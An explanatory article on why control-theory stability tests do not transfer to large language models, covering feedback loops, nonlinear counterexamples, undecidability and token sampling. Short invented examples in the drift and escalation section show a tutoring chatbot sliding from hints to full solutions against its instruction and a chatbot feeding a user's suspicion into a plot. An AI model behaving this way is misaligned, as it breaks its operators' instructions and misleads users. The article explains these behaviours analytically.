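# Why stability tests from control theory do not carry over to large language models, and what is used instead

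## What does a stability test prove, and what does it assume?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how systems change over time and how to steer them. One of its central questions is whether a machine will return to normal running after a disturbance or move further away from it. Engineers use stability tests to calculate the answer for aircraft, power grids and amplifiers, often before the machine is switched on. A similar question now comes up for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they produce text step by step and take in their own earlier output.

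### State, feedback and equilibrium

The state of a system is everything about it now that determines what it does next, or how likely each possibility is. Åström and Murray (2008) give the planets as an example in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook. The planets' state consists of their present positions and velocities, and an astronomer who knows these can predict the orbits without knowing where the planets were last year. A system's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through.

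In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its later input. An early engineering example is the governor of a steam engine, which has two metal balls that spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls move apart and pull on a linkage that closes the throttle, which slows the engine. This loop keeps the speed nearly constant under a changing load. Other loops do harm. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and the amplifier makes it louder still, until a howl fills the room. Åström and Murray count oscillation and runaway behaviour among the drawbacks of feedback. They also warn that ordinary reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular because each part of the loop influences the other, which is why the field turned to formal methods.

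An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in unless disturbed. A pendulum on a rigid rod has two, one hanging straight down and one balanced straight up. An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances stay small. Formally, for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that every trajectory that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. A stable equilibrium is asymptotically stable if small disturbances also die out. The hanging pendulum is stable even without friction, because a small push leaves it swinging in a small arc. Friction makes it asymptotically stable. The upright pendulum is unstable.

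The definition of stability covers every starting point within δ and all later times. A proof can establish this, but simulations cannot, however many are run, because each follows one starting point for a limited time.

### From one number to a matrix

The simplest system with a stability test has a single number as its state:

x(k+1) = a · x(k)

Here x is the distance from equilibrium, k counts the steps and a is a constant. After k steps the disturbance is a^k times its original size. With a = 0.9, a disturbance of 1 shrinks to about 0.005 after 50 steps. With a = 1.1 it grows to about 117. After one step the two systems stand at 0.9 and 1.1, and an observer could easily take the difference for noise. The test is whether a, ignoring its sign, is below 1. (A negative a makes the disturbance jump from one side to the other at each step.)

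Such small models have practical uses. Åström and Murray describe an IBM e-mail server whose load followed this equation with a = 0.43 and a step of one minute, plus a term for the number of connections the administrator allowed. The load is measured as a deviation from its normal level. If the connection limit is held constant, about 1.5 per cent of a disturbance remains after five minutes.

Most systems need several numbers to describe their state. Engineers collect them in a vector x and replace a by a matrix A, so that x(k+1) = A · x(k). A disturbance can then grow even if every entry of A is below 1. For example, suppose there are two variables, and at each step each becomes 0.5 times itself plus 0.6 times the other. If both start at 1, both move to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the disturbance grows by 10 per cent at every step. If one starts at 1 and the other at −1, they move to −0.1 and 0.1,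 so the disturbance changes sign and shrinks to a tenth of its size. The factors 1.1 and −0.1 are the eigenvalues of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Any other disturbance is a mixture of these two, and its growing part eventually far exceeds its shrinking part. A push of 1 on the first variable alone leaves both variables near 59 after 50 steps.

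Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which correspond to disturbances that oscillate. The equilibrium at zero is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle, the circle of radius 1 around zero in the complex plane. Chen's lecture slides, *Stability*, tabulate the remaining cases. One eigenvalue outside the circle is enough for instability. Eigenvalues on the circle need more care, because a repeated one can let a disturbance grow slowly, by a fixed amount per step. For a system that runs continuously to be asymptotically stable, every eigenvalue must instead have a negative real part. Language models work in steps, so the unit circle condition is the closer analogue.

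Passing a stability test proves that a disturbance eventually dies away, but it puts no useful limit on how large the disturbance gets first. Suppose a system has two variables. At each step, the first becomes 0.9 times itself plus 5 times the second, and the second shrinks by a factor of 0.9. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system is asymptotically stable. Yet a disturbance of 1 in the second variable drives the first up to about 19 around the tenth step before the disturbance dies away.

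### The Routh–Hurwitz and Nyquist tests

In the nineteenth century, Edward Routh and Adolf Hurwitz each found a way to test the stability of continuous-time systems without computing eigenvalues, which is laborious by hand. Their test uses the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the eigenvalues, to count the roots with a positive real part. A system with the cubic s³ + a₁s² + a₂s + a₃ is stable if and only if all three coefficients are positive and a₁a₂ exceeds a₃. Chen (2021) works through the example 2s⁴ + s³ + 3s² + 5s + 10. The test builds a table from the coefficients, and the first column is 2, 1, −7, about 6.4, and 10. The sign changes twice down this column, so two roots have a positive real part and the system is unstable, even though every coefficient of the polynomial is positive. The Jury test plays the same role for systems that run in steps.

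Harry Nyquist published his test in 1932 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where engineers were struggling with amplifiers that broke into oscillation. An engineer cuts the feedback loop open, sends in a sine wave, and records how much the wave's size and timing have changed when it returns to the cut. Doing this at every frequency gives a curve in the complex plane. The engineer can then use that curve and the number of unstable modes in the opened loop to calculate the number of unstable modes in the closed loop. If the opened loop is stable, the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve makes no net turn around the point −1, where a wave would return with just the strength and timing needed to sustain itself.

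Nyquist's curve also shows how close a stable system is to instability. The gain margin is the smallest factor by which the amplification around the loop can rise before the closed loop becomes unstable. In one of the textbook's examples, the curve crosses the negative axis at −0.5. Doubling the amplification moves the crossing to −1, so the gain margin is 2. Åström and Murray consider a gain margin of 2 to 5 reasonable. The margin matters because no model is exact. With a margin of 2, the true amplification can be almost twice the engineer's estimate and the machine will still be stable.

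A single margin can mislead, however. The same textbook has a loop with a gain margin of 266 whose curve still passes close to −1, and whose output oscillates heavily after a sudden change of input. In another of its examples, a sine wave of a certain frequency comes back twelve times as large and exactly in step, yet the closed loop is stable, and cutting the amplification to a fifth makes it unstable. Even in the simple systems that these tests cover, a signal that comes back stronger does not prove that the system will run away.

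### What the tests assume

These tests give definite answers because the engineer has already supplied a great deal. Six assumptions stand behind them.

The first assumption is a known model, which may be a matrix, a polynomial or a measured response curve. The test's result applies to the model, and it holds for the machine only as far as the two agree. The figure of 0.43 for the e-mail server came from data gathered around one level of load, so it doesn't predict how the server behaves at ten times that level.

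The next assumption is that the system is linear, meaning that its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. The response to a disturbance of 100 is then 100 times the response to a disturbance of 1, so a test on small disturbances also covers large ones. Real devices are only approximately linear, and only within some range. For nonlinear systems, engineers have other tools, such as Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that decrease along every path of the system.

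The rules must also stay the same over time. If they change, a system can be unstable even though each rule passes a stability test on its own. For example, suppose one rule replaces the pair (x, y) by (2y, 0) and another replaces it by (0, 2x). Applying either rule twice turns every pair into (0, 0), so each rule alone is stable. But if the two rules alternate, the pair (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and so on without limit.

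A less obvious assumption is that the set of state variables stays fixed. Multiplying by A repeatedly makes sense only if each step's output has the same form as its input. A pendulum meets this condition because its state always consists of an angle and a velocity.

The test also assumes an equilibrium of interest. Stability here is a property of a particular state, as the pendulum's two positions show, so someone has to choose the state the system should stay near. This choice is easy to miss in linear systems, because zero is always an equilibrium and its stability determines the stability of the whole system.

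Finally, "small" and "near" require a meaningful measure of distance, which is easy to find for an angle. In a linear system with a fixed number of variables, switching from degrees to radians changes the numbers but not whether the system is stable. In other settings, whether a system counts as stable can depend on how distance is measured.

### How a language model becomes a feedback loop

A language model takes in a text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary.

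Nearly all current large models are transformers, a design that works as a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. (Researchers also compute embeddings of whole texts, in order to measure how far apart two answers are.) At each token position the embedding is the starting value of a vector known as the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a single-author preprint from the company Leo AI, writes this as

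x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

where ℓ is the number of the layer and f_ℓ is what that layer computes. This is already a system that runs in steps, though a short one: Farid puts the usual depth at between 6 and about 100 layers. Each layer also has its own f.

The model uses the last vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one token at random, a step called sampling. The probability of picking a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and 62 per cent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into a fixed rule of always picking the token with the highest score, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

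The feedback occurs when the program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the whole stack again on the longer text. In Farid's notation, the context s(n) becomes s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1)), where y(n+1) is the new token. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, do not change while it generates text, so the state is the context. With random sampling, the state sets the probabilities for the next token but does not determine which one is chosen. This already raises difficulties for the six assumptions, beginning with the fact that the state gets longer at every step.

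This loop runs inside wider ones. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, and both go into the context for the answer after that. In an agent loop, the surrounding program carries out actions triggered by the model's output, such as running code, searching the web or editing a file, and puts the results in the context. The state then extends beyond the text. If an agent changes a file at step 10 and opens it again at step 200, its earlier output returns as input from the disk, even if the context no longer holds any trace of the edit. A claim about stability therefore has to name the loop it refers to, because a model may write sound sentences in a conversation that is going steadily wrong.

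### Drift, escalation and instability

People often call anything that goes wrong in a long language model run "unstable". The invented examples below illustrate three terms that are worth distinguishing.

Drift is gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from a stated reference over turns or steps. For example, a tutoring program might be instructed to give hints and never solutions. At turn 5 it gives a hint, at turn 20 it supplies the first line of the answer, and at turn 40 it writes out the whole answer. The instruction is the reference, and without it the change in behaviour would not count as drift. A system can drift and still pass a stability test. The rule x(k+1) = 0.9 · x(k) + 0.5 has a single equilibrium, at 5, and it is asymptotically stable. If the reference is 0, a run that starts there has moved to about 3.3 after ten steps. Two runs that start a distance of 1 apart move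 closer together. The system passes the test because every run converges to 5, even though the reference is 0.

Escalation is drift toward greater severity in which each step makes a further step more likely. For example, a user tells a chatbot that a colleague has not answered an email, and the chatbot suggests that the colleague may be avoiding the user. The user then takes the avoidance as fact and looks for a motive, the chatbot offers one, and some turns later they are discussing a plot. This differs from the case of the tutor that merely grows lax because each answer remains in the context as apparent evidence for the next.

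A system is unstable when small differences in its input, state or arithmetic grow into large differences in its output. Suppose two copies of a coding agent receive the same task, but one prompt ends with a stray space. Their outputs are identical for a few dozen tokens. Then the extra space reverses the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, and one copy begins by reading the existing tests while the other begins by rewriting a function. An hour later, they have written two quite different programs. Both programs may work, and both agents may have followed their instructions.

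## Why does a test for linear systems fail on nonlinear ones?

A nonlinear system has no single matrix to test, so engineers construct one. They choose an equilibrium and replace the system near it with the closest linear system, which is called linearisation. The matrix of this linear system is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each variable's next value with respect to each variable's present value. If all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. This conclusion holds only near the equilibrium, and the test does not determine how near.

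### How far a linear test reaches

The rule x(k+1) = 0.5 · x(k) + x(k)³ has a derivative of 0.5 at zero, so zero passes the test comfortably. A run that starts at 0.70 falls to about 0.04 in ten steps. One that starts at 0.72 rises to 0.76 after two steps, 3.3 after six and more than 50,000 after eight. The boundary between these outcomes is √0.5, or about 0.707, where the cube adds exactly as much as the halving removes.

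This boundary cannot be calculated from the figure of 0.5 alone. If the cubic term is 10,000x³, the derivative at zero is still 0.5, but every starting point more than about 0.007 from zero diverges. An eigenvalue far inside the unit circle means only that very small disturbances die out quickly, and larger ones may still grow.

When an eigenvalue lies on the unit circle, linearisation cannot show whether the system is stable. The rules x + x³ and x − x³ both have a slope of 1 at zero, yet small disturbances grow under the first and shrink under the second. The same problem arises in continuous systems when an eigenvalue has a real part of zero. Stability then depends on the higher-order terms, and Korda (2026) recounts in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold showed no algebraic criterion can determine it in general.

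Away from the equilibrium, the Jacobian itself changes from place to place. Each step multiplies the gap between two nearby trajectories by the Jacobian at their current position, so a long run multiplies it by many different matrices in turn. The two alternating rules from the discussion of time-varying systems show how badly this can go. As matrices they are

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

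The matrices A and B have only zero eigenvalues, but their product BA has an eigenvalue of 4, so applying A and then B repeatedly can make the state grow fourfold every two steps. This happens because A stretches one direction and turns the result into the direction that B stretches.

### Three conjectures and their counterexamples

Engineers had some reason to hope that a linear test could cover the whole range of a nonlinear system. In 1877 Ivan Vyshnegradsky derived stability conditions for a steam engine with a governor, using a linearised model that left out dry friction. He conjectured that an engine meeting these conditions would settle from any starting state. *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) describes how Andronov and Maier later proved the conjecture.

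In 1949 Mark Aizerman asked whether the same holds for a class of feedback loops in which everything is linear except one component, which turns a signal e into f(e). Suppose that the graph of f lies between two straight lines through zero, with slopes k₁ and k₂, and that the loop would be stable if f were replaced by any straight line through zero between them. Aizerman conjectured that the loop with f is then stable from every starting state. Nikolai Krasovsky published a counterexample in 1952, with two state variables and solutions that go to infinity.

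Rudolf Kalman proposed a stricter version in 1957. He required the slope of f at every point, not just its graph, to stay within the limits. For continuous systems, this conjecture is true with up to three state variables and false with four or more. For systems that run in steps, it is false even with two.

In many of these counterexamples, the equilibrium is stable and no trajectory goes to infinity, but a sustained oscillation also exists. Kuznetsov and colleagues call such an oscillation hidden if no trajectory starting near an equilibrium leads to it. They show one in a model of a damper for flutter, a self-sustaining vibration in aircraft. Small disturbances die out but larger ones lead to a steady oscillation, so an engineer who tests the damper only with small pushes will not see it.

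Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe went further in 1960. They conjectured that if the Jacobian passes the linear test at every point of the space, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. This is true in two dimensions. In 1997 Anna Cima and four colleagues published a counterexample with three variables, built entirely from polynomials. A version of it that runs in steps is

x(k+1) = 0.5x + z·d²
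y(k+1) = 0.5y − d²
z(k+1) = 0.5z

where d stands for x + yz and the right-hand sides use the values at step k. All three eigenvalues of the Jacobian are 0.5 at every point, as good a result as the cubic rule gives at zero alone. Yet the state (12.25, −14, 0.375) moves to (24.5, −56, 0.1875), and from then on x doubles and y quadruples at every step. The directions in which the Jacobian stretches keep turning as the state moves, much as they do when A and B alternate.

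### Tests for nonlinear systems and what they cost

Aleksandr Lyapunov's method proves stability without eigenvalues. An engineer looks for a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. V is like the height of a marble that keeps dropping until it rests at the bottom of a bowl. For the cubic rule, V = x² works. One step multiplies x by 0.5 + x², so V falls as long as that factor is below 1, which is true when x is between −0.707 and 0.707. This range is the entire region that the linear test missed.

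A proof that covers every starting point also requires V to grow without limit in all directions. Barbashin and Krasovsky introduced this condition in 1952, along with a system that shows why it matters. Their function V = y² + x²/(1 + x²) falls along every path of that system, but it never exceeds 1 on the x-axis. V can therefore fall while the state moves ever further out, and the system does have a region of instability.

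The difficulty is finding V. Barbashin conceded that the methods for constructing such functions were not effective enough for work on a concrete system. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2012) proves that, for differential equations with polynomial terms up to the third degree, it is NP-hard to decide whether a quadratic V works near the equilibrium. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can answer this question in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A stable system always has some smooth V, but it may not have a simple one. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) presents a polynomial system with only two variables that is stable from every starting point but has no polynomial V.

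A computer can still search for a function V that proves a nonlinear system is stable. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) describes such a search for systems controlled by a neural network. It relies on an exact description of the ReLU, a common building block of networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0. With the network in this polynomial form, the search for a polynomial V becomes a convex optimisation problem that standard software can handle. Finding a V proves that the system is stable, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is unstable. The paper's examples go up to 50 state variables and networks of several hundred neurons, far smaller than a language model.

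Contraction is a stronger property that is sometimes easier to check. A map is a contraction if its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, is below 1. Every pair of trajectories then converges, and all of them end at a single equilibrium that the engineer need not know in advance. The price is that many stable systems do not qualify. The slope of the cubic rule is 0.5 + 3x², which is below 1 only for x between −0.408 and 0.408, so contraction certifies a little over half of the true region. (Attention, the operation through which tokens in a transformer influence each other, need not even have a finite Lipschitz constant.)

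The choice of distance matters here too. In the earlier two-variable system, 5 times the second variable feeds into the first. The system is stable, but one step can stretch a distance more than fivefold, so it is not a contraction. If the second variable is measured in units a hundred times smaller, the 5 becomes 0.05 and the same system is a contraction. Trial and error is enough to find suitable units for two variables, but with thousands of variables and a nonlinear map, finding them is about as hard as finding V.

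The small-gain theorem needs less information. It splits the loop into two parts, each with a gain, which is the largest factor by which that part can enlarge a signal. If the product of the gains is below 1, the loop is stable. For the cubic rule, one part is x(k+1) = 0.5 · x(k) + u(k). Its gain is 2, because a constant input of 1 builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. The other part feeds back u = x³, and its gain is r² as long as x stays within r of zero. The product, 2r², is below 1 for any r under 0.707. But the proof must also show that the trajectory never leaves that range, and the usual bound guarantees this only for starting values within about 0.27 of zero.

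The small-gain theorem also does not account for timing. The textbook loop that returns a sine wave twelve times as large fails the theorem's condition by a wide margin, even though the loop is stable.

The circle criterion and the Popov criterion are two further tests for the loops of Aizerman's conjecture, and both use Nyquist's curve. For a component with a constant slope k, the curve must make no net turn around the point −1/k. For the loop to be stable at every slope between k₁ and k₂, the curve must therefore stay clear of the segment from −1/k₁ to −1/k₂, but Krasovsky's counterexample shows that this is not enough for a nonlinear f. The circle criterion replaces the segment with the disc that has the segment as its diameter. If both slopes are positive, the opened loop is stable, and the curve neither enters the disc nor goes around it, then the closed loop is stable for every f between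 the two lines, including one that changes over time.

Popov's criterion, from 1959, applies only when f does not change over time, but it can show that more loops are stable. Aizerman had doubts and asked a young researcher, Efim Rosenwasser, to find the gap in Popov's paper. But according to Kuznetsov and colleagues, Rosenwasser confirmed the result.

Both criteria require everything outside f to be linear and known, and a loop that fails them may still be stable. Researchers have extended the idea to neural networks by bounding each activation function between two lines or by a similar constraint. Korda points out that these bounds are typically inexact, so the proof must cover many functions the network does not compute.

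### Questions that no algorithm can settle

All of these tests can end without an answer. Mathematicians have proved that stability is undecidable for several simple classes of system, meaning that no algorithm can take any system in such a class and always stop with a correct answer about whether it is stable.

The best-known case is due to Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. Their systems have the form

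x(k+1) = sat(A · x(k))

where sat clips every entry of a vector to the range from −1 to 1. This is one layer of a simple neural network, applied to its own output again and again. Near zero nothing gets clipped, so the eigenvalues of A settle stability there. The undecidable question is whether every trajectory, from any start, goes to zero.

Clipping keeps every state small, but it can also prevent a disturbance from dying out. Suppose x becomes 2x − 0.75y and y becomes 3x − y at each step. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, and without clipping the state (1, 1) moves to (1.25, 2), then to (1, 1.75), and then decays toward zero. Clipping changes (1.25, 2) back to (1, 1), so the system stays there forever.

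A person can find such a trap by hand when there are only two variables, but with more variables, a system of this kind can carry out any computation. Blondel and colleagues store the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the digits of the state variables. Multiplying or dividing by a fixed number then moves along the tape, and clipping lets the system choose between steps, as an "if" statement does in a program. An algorithm that could decide whether any such system is stable could therefore also decide whether a given Turing machine halts from every possible configuration. Hooper had proved that no algorithm can do this, so no algorithm can decide stability for these systems either.

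As a result, an engineer who simulates a clipped system can't calculate from the number of variables alone how long to run it before concluding that it will never settle. For infinitely many values of n, some clipped system with n variables reaches zero from every start but takes more than 2ⁿ steps from some starts. Blondel and colleagues add that the same is true with any other computable function of n in place of 2ⁿ.

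The same problem arises for ReLU networks because sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, so a network with one hidden layer can reproduce any clipped system exactly. Korda used this identity to show that stability is undecidable for linear systems controlled by a ReLU network. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is also undecidable whether a system controlled by a neural network will ever reach a given set of states, even for a single starting point and a network with whole-number weights and one hidden layer.

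*The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) extends the result to model predictive control (MPC), a method widely used in industry, in which the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step to choose its next action. One of the paper's constructions has a linear plant, x(k+1) = 2A · x(k) + u(k), and a controller that looks one step ahead. The controller minimises the sum of the squares of its action u and the next state, and must keep that state between −1 and 1. The best action makes the next state exactly sat(A · x(k)). In another construction, the question remains undecidable with just three state variables and six inputs.

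The difficulty remains even in smooth systems, such as those defined by polynomials, which lack the corners of clipping and ReLU. In 1976 Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide stability for differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides. In September 2026 Korda proved that no such algorithm exists for Lyapunov stability, which requires small disturbances to stay small. His proof works with as few as five variables and uses homogeneous polynomials, whose terms all have the same degree. Such a system behaves the same at every scale except for its speed, so considering only a small neighbourhood does not make the question easier.

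A month later, in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved the corresponding result for convergence from every starting point. It holds for every odd degree from three upwards, provided there are enough variables. They also cite a theorem by Blondel and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can decide whether all trajectories stay bounded in systems that switch between several matrices, as in the example of A and B. The papers from autumn 2026 are preprints, but both Korda and Shevchenko et al. also wrote their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

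Particular systems can still be proved stable. An engineer can design a controller around a known V or find a V afterwards, and either gives a valid proof. Stability is also decidable for some classes of system, including clipped systems with a symmetric matrix A. Even in an undecidable class, a stable system can be confirmed as stable. For a clipped system whose matrix passes the eigenvalue test, a program can track the whole box of states from −1 to 1 step by step and stop once the image of the box lies strictly inside the box. The program eventually stops if the system is stable but runs forever if it is unstable, so while it is still running, nobody can tell which case they are in. Löfberg concludes that a general method must sometimes return no verdict, confine itself to sufficient conditions, or run forever on some systems.

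Another option is to ask a weaker question. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, allow an algorithm to answer either "stable" or "unstable under some numerical perturbation of at most δ", where δ is a small margin that the user sets. They also limit the running time and the range of states. With these limits, an algorithm exists for any δ. Without the time limit, the question becomes undecidable again, even with the margin. The engineer therefore no longer learns whether the system stays stable forever, which was the reason for wanting a proof instead of a simulation. The algorithm still improves on simulation because its answer covers every starting state in the range. But it needs an explicit mathematical description of the system, and the computation can be very heavy.

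### When training passes the linear limit

In the cubic rule and the clipped system, the linear test classifies an equilibrium as stable even though the system never returns to it after a larger disturbance. The opposite error can occur in neural network training, where the linear test predicts divergence that does not happen.

Training usually works by gradient descent. At each step the program computes the slope of the loss, a number that measures the network's errors, and moves every weight slightly downhill. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks when this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 21 the factor is −1.1, so the weight jumps across the minimum at each step and lands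 10 per cent further away.

A network has one direction for each weight, and the largest curvature in any direction is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. By the linear test, training should diverge once this eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. In practice, it often stays near 2/η while training continues, which researchers call the edge of stability. Farid, who cites 2021 work by Cohen and colleagues, measured the eigenvalues in a small transformer and found several that were 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, yet the network continued to train. Along the direction in which the weights moved, the curvature equalled 2/η, where the factor is −1 and the jumps neither grow nor shrink.

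A system can exceed the limit without diverging, as an example with a single weight x shows. Suppose the loss is a valley that curves at the bottom and straightens out higher up, with slope tanh(x). The curvature at the minimum is 1, so with a learning rate of 2.2, each step near the minimum multiplies x by about −1.2. The weight switches sides at every step, and its distance from the minimum grows by about 20 per cent. The growth slows as the weight reaches the straighter parts of the valley, and the weight eventually jumps between about 0.55 and −0.55 indefinitely.

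The linear test correctly identifies this minimum as unstable, but that does not imply divergence, because the curvature at the minimum does not describe the valley further up. In a network with many weights, the weights can oscillate like this along a few directions while the loss keeps falling along others. Farid therefore warns against treating a curvature above 2/η as a sign of divergence. The curvature is also harder to measure at this point, because the largest eigenvalues lie close together and change order at every step. Power iteration, a common way to estimate the largest eigenvalue, can then return a value that is too low.

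## What in a language model violates the assumptions of stability tests?

Researchers who study language models as dynamical systems disagree about how much of the classical theory they can use. Tacheny (2025) argues in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* that stability theory "does not directly transfer" to loops in which a model keeps rewriting its own text. About a year later, Farid listed tools of nonlinear dynamics, including stability analysis, chaos theory and the theory of escape from a potential well, and wrote that "these tools transfer directly".

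Tacheny and Farid study different objects. Tacheny's state is a text, and he wants to know whether its meaning settles. The operation that turns one text into the next has no closed formula, and nobody can check whether it has the derivative or the Lipschitz constant that the classical theorems require. He computes embeddings only afterwards, to measure the texts. Farid studies numbers, such as the vectors that pass through the layers and the scores from which the program samples each token. One of his main examples is the repetition loop, in which a model repeats the same words until a different token happens to be sampled. How long the loop lasts depends on the gap between the score of the repeated token and that of the highest-scoring alternative, so he can estimate the chance of escape without knowing what the words mean.

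Tacheny and Farid also qualify their claims. Tacheny keeps the words "trajectory" and "attractor" but redefines them through measurements on runs of limited length. Farid concedes that the small number of layers and the growing context limit which theorems carry over unchanged. The table compares the two kinds of object with the six assumptions of the linear tests.

| Assumption | Vectors passing through the layers | Text in a conversation or agent loop |
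|---|---|---|
| A known model | Holds for anyone who has the weights | Holds only in part, because nobody has a model of the user |
| Linearity | Fails, but a Jacobian exists | Fails, and no Jacobian exists |
| Rules that stay the same | Fails, because each layer has its own weights | Fails, because users and tools keep adding input |
| A fixed set of state variables | Holds for a text of given length | Fails, because the context grows |
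| An equilibrium of interest | Fails, because the run ends at the last layer | Usually fails, because text that stops changing is seldom the goal |
| A meaningful distance | Holds, although the choice of units matters | Fails for meaning and harm |

Regarding the first row, researchers can examine a language model closely when its weights are public, even though people often call such models black boxes. They can run the model millions of times, observe every number in it and compute its derivatives exactly, as Farid points out. Most engineers can't do this much with a real machine. The weights describe the model exactly, but there are billions of them, too many for the proof methods that work on small networks, and they leave out the people and programs in the loop with the model.

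### The state grows and the tokens jump

The eigenvalue test assumes that each step multiplies the state by the same square matrix. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so a context of 1,000 tokens enters the layers as 768,000 numbers. Adding one token increases this to 768,768. A matrix that maps the smaller set to the larger one is not square, so it has no eigenvalues to compare with the unit circle.

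A growing context cannot have an equilibrium either, because every step makes it longer, so it never maps to itself. Farid therefore treats statements about loops and attractors in text as statements about the most recent tokens, which are only part of the state. Two conversations can end with the same hundred tokens and still continue differently if one contains an instruction 5,000 tokens earlier.

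The state can have a fixed size if the program pads short texts with blanks and drops the oldest token once the text reaches a maximum length. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) describes language models this way. However, the model can lose part of its instructions when the program drops those tokens, and its behaviour may change at that moment without any outside disturbance.

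Another problem, noted by Soatto and colleagues, is that a token cannot change continuously, because a point halfway between the vectors of two words is generally not the vector of any word. The smallest disturbance to a text is therefore one changed token, but the definition of stability concerns arbitrarily small disturbances. Suppose that the distance between two texts is the number of positions at which they differ, and that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. With δ = 0.5, the only text within δ of an equilibrium is the equilibrium itself, which does not change. Applied literally, the definition then counts every equilibrium as stable, even one that the model would never return to after a single typing error.

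Random sampling can make two runs diverge without any disturbance. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the likelier token has a probability of 73 per cent at temperature 1. Two copies of the model with identical contexts pick the same token about 61 per cent of the time, and after ten such choices the chance that they have agreed every time is below 1 per cent. In ordinary text many choices are closer to certain, so real copies usually agree for longer. Control theory does have definitions of stability for random systems, which concern the probability of leaving some region or the way a whole distribution of states changes over time.

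Researchers can avoid both the jumps and the randomness of choosing a token by feeding back an average of the token vectors instead, but the loop then no longer produces ordinary text.

### Users and tools add input at every step

Engineers can often handle outside input by proving that a small input causes only a small response. A useful language model cannot meet this condition, because adding "not" to an instruction should reverse what the model does, and a three-word message should be enough to switch a long conversation from English to French.

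Soatto and colleagues examine how far such steering can go. They argue that some prompt can bring a well-trained model, as they define it, to any meaning, though perhaps only with a small probability. Under further conditions, an agent that chooses the inputs can do so almost certainly. They call their paper a provisional first attempt, and its conclusions depend on how well real models fit the definitions. If they are right, the bare model cannot be stable against every possible user, because a skilled adversary could steer it to any meaning.

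Most users are not adversaries, but no equation describes how a tired or frightened person will reply to the model. The model also receives other people's text through web pages, error messages and files. Testing the model separately on each kind of input that seems likely would not show that it is stable when those inputs are mixed, because two rules that are stable on their own can produce unlimited growth when they alternate.

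### The desired behaviour is rarely an equilibrium

The engineer of a steam engine wants its speed to return to one value, whereas a person talking to a chatbot wants the conversation to progress, and a coding agent should finish its task and stop.

Repetition is the nearest thing to an equilibrium in generated text. If a model writes the same word forever, its recent tokens stay the same from one step to the next. Farid contrasts this with mechanics, where a system usually fails by leaving a stable state, as when a ship capsizes. In text generation the stable state is itself the failure, so a stability test on the recent tokens could certify exactly the behaviour that developers try to remove.

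There are exceptions, such as a program that polishes a sentence, which should eventually stop changing it. Tacheny built one of his loops with this aim. Control theory can also prove that a system follows a moving reference or stays within an allowed set of states, but someone has to specify the reference or the set. An autopilot has a planned path in coordinates, whereas a tutoring program would need a description of the acceptable replies to anything a student might type.

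### No agreed distance for meaning or harm

A stability claim needs both a reference and a way to measure distance from it. Counting changed words is a poor measure. "Take one tablet every eight hours" and "Take eight tablets every hour" share most of their words, but following the second could kill someone. Two sentences can also mean the same thing without sharing any words.

For this reason Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. The classifier must come from outside the text, usually from human judgement, and they point out that two annotators can give the same sentence contrary meanings. They also distinguish a loop over tokens from a loop over meanings, and leave the stability of the second open as an important question beyond the scope of their paper.

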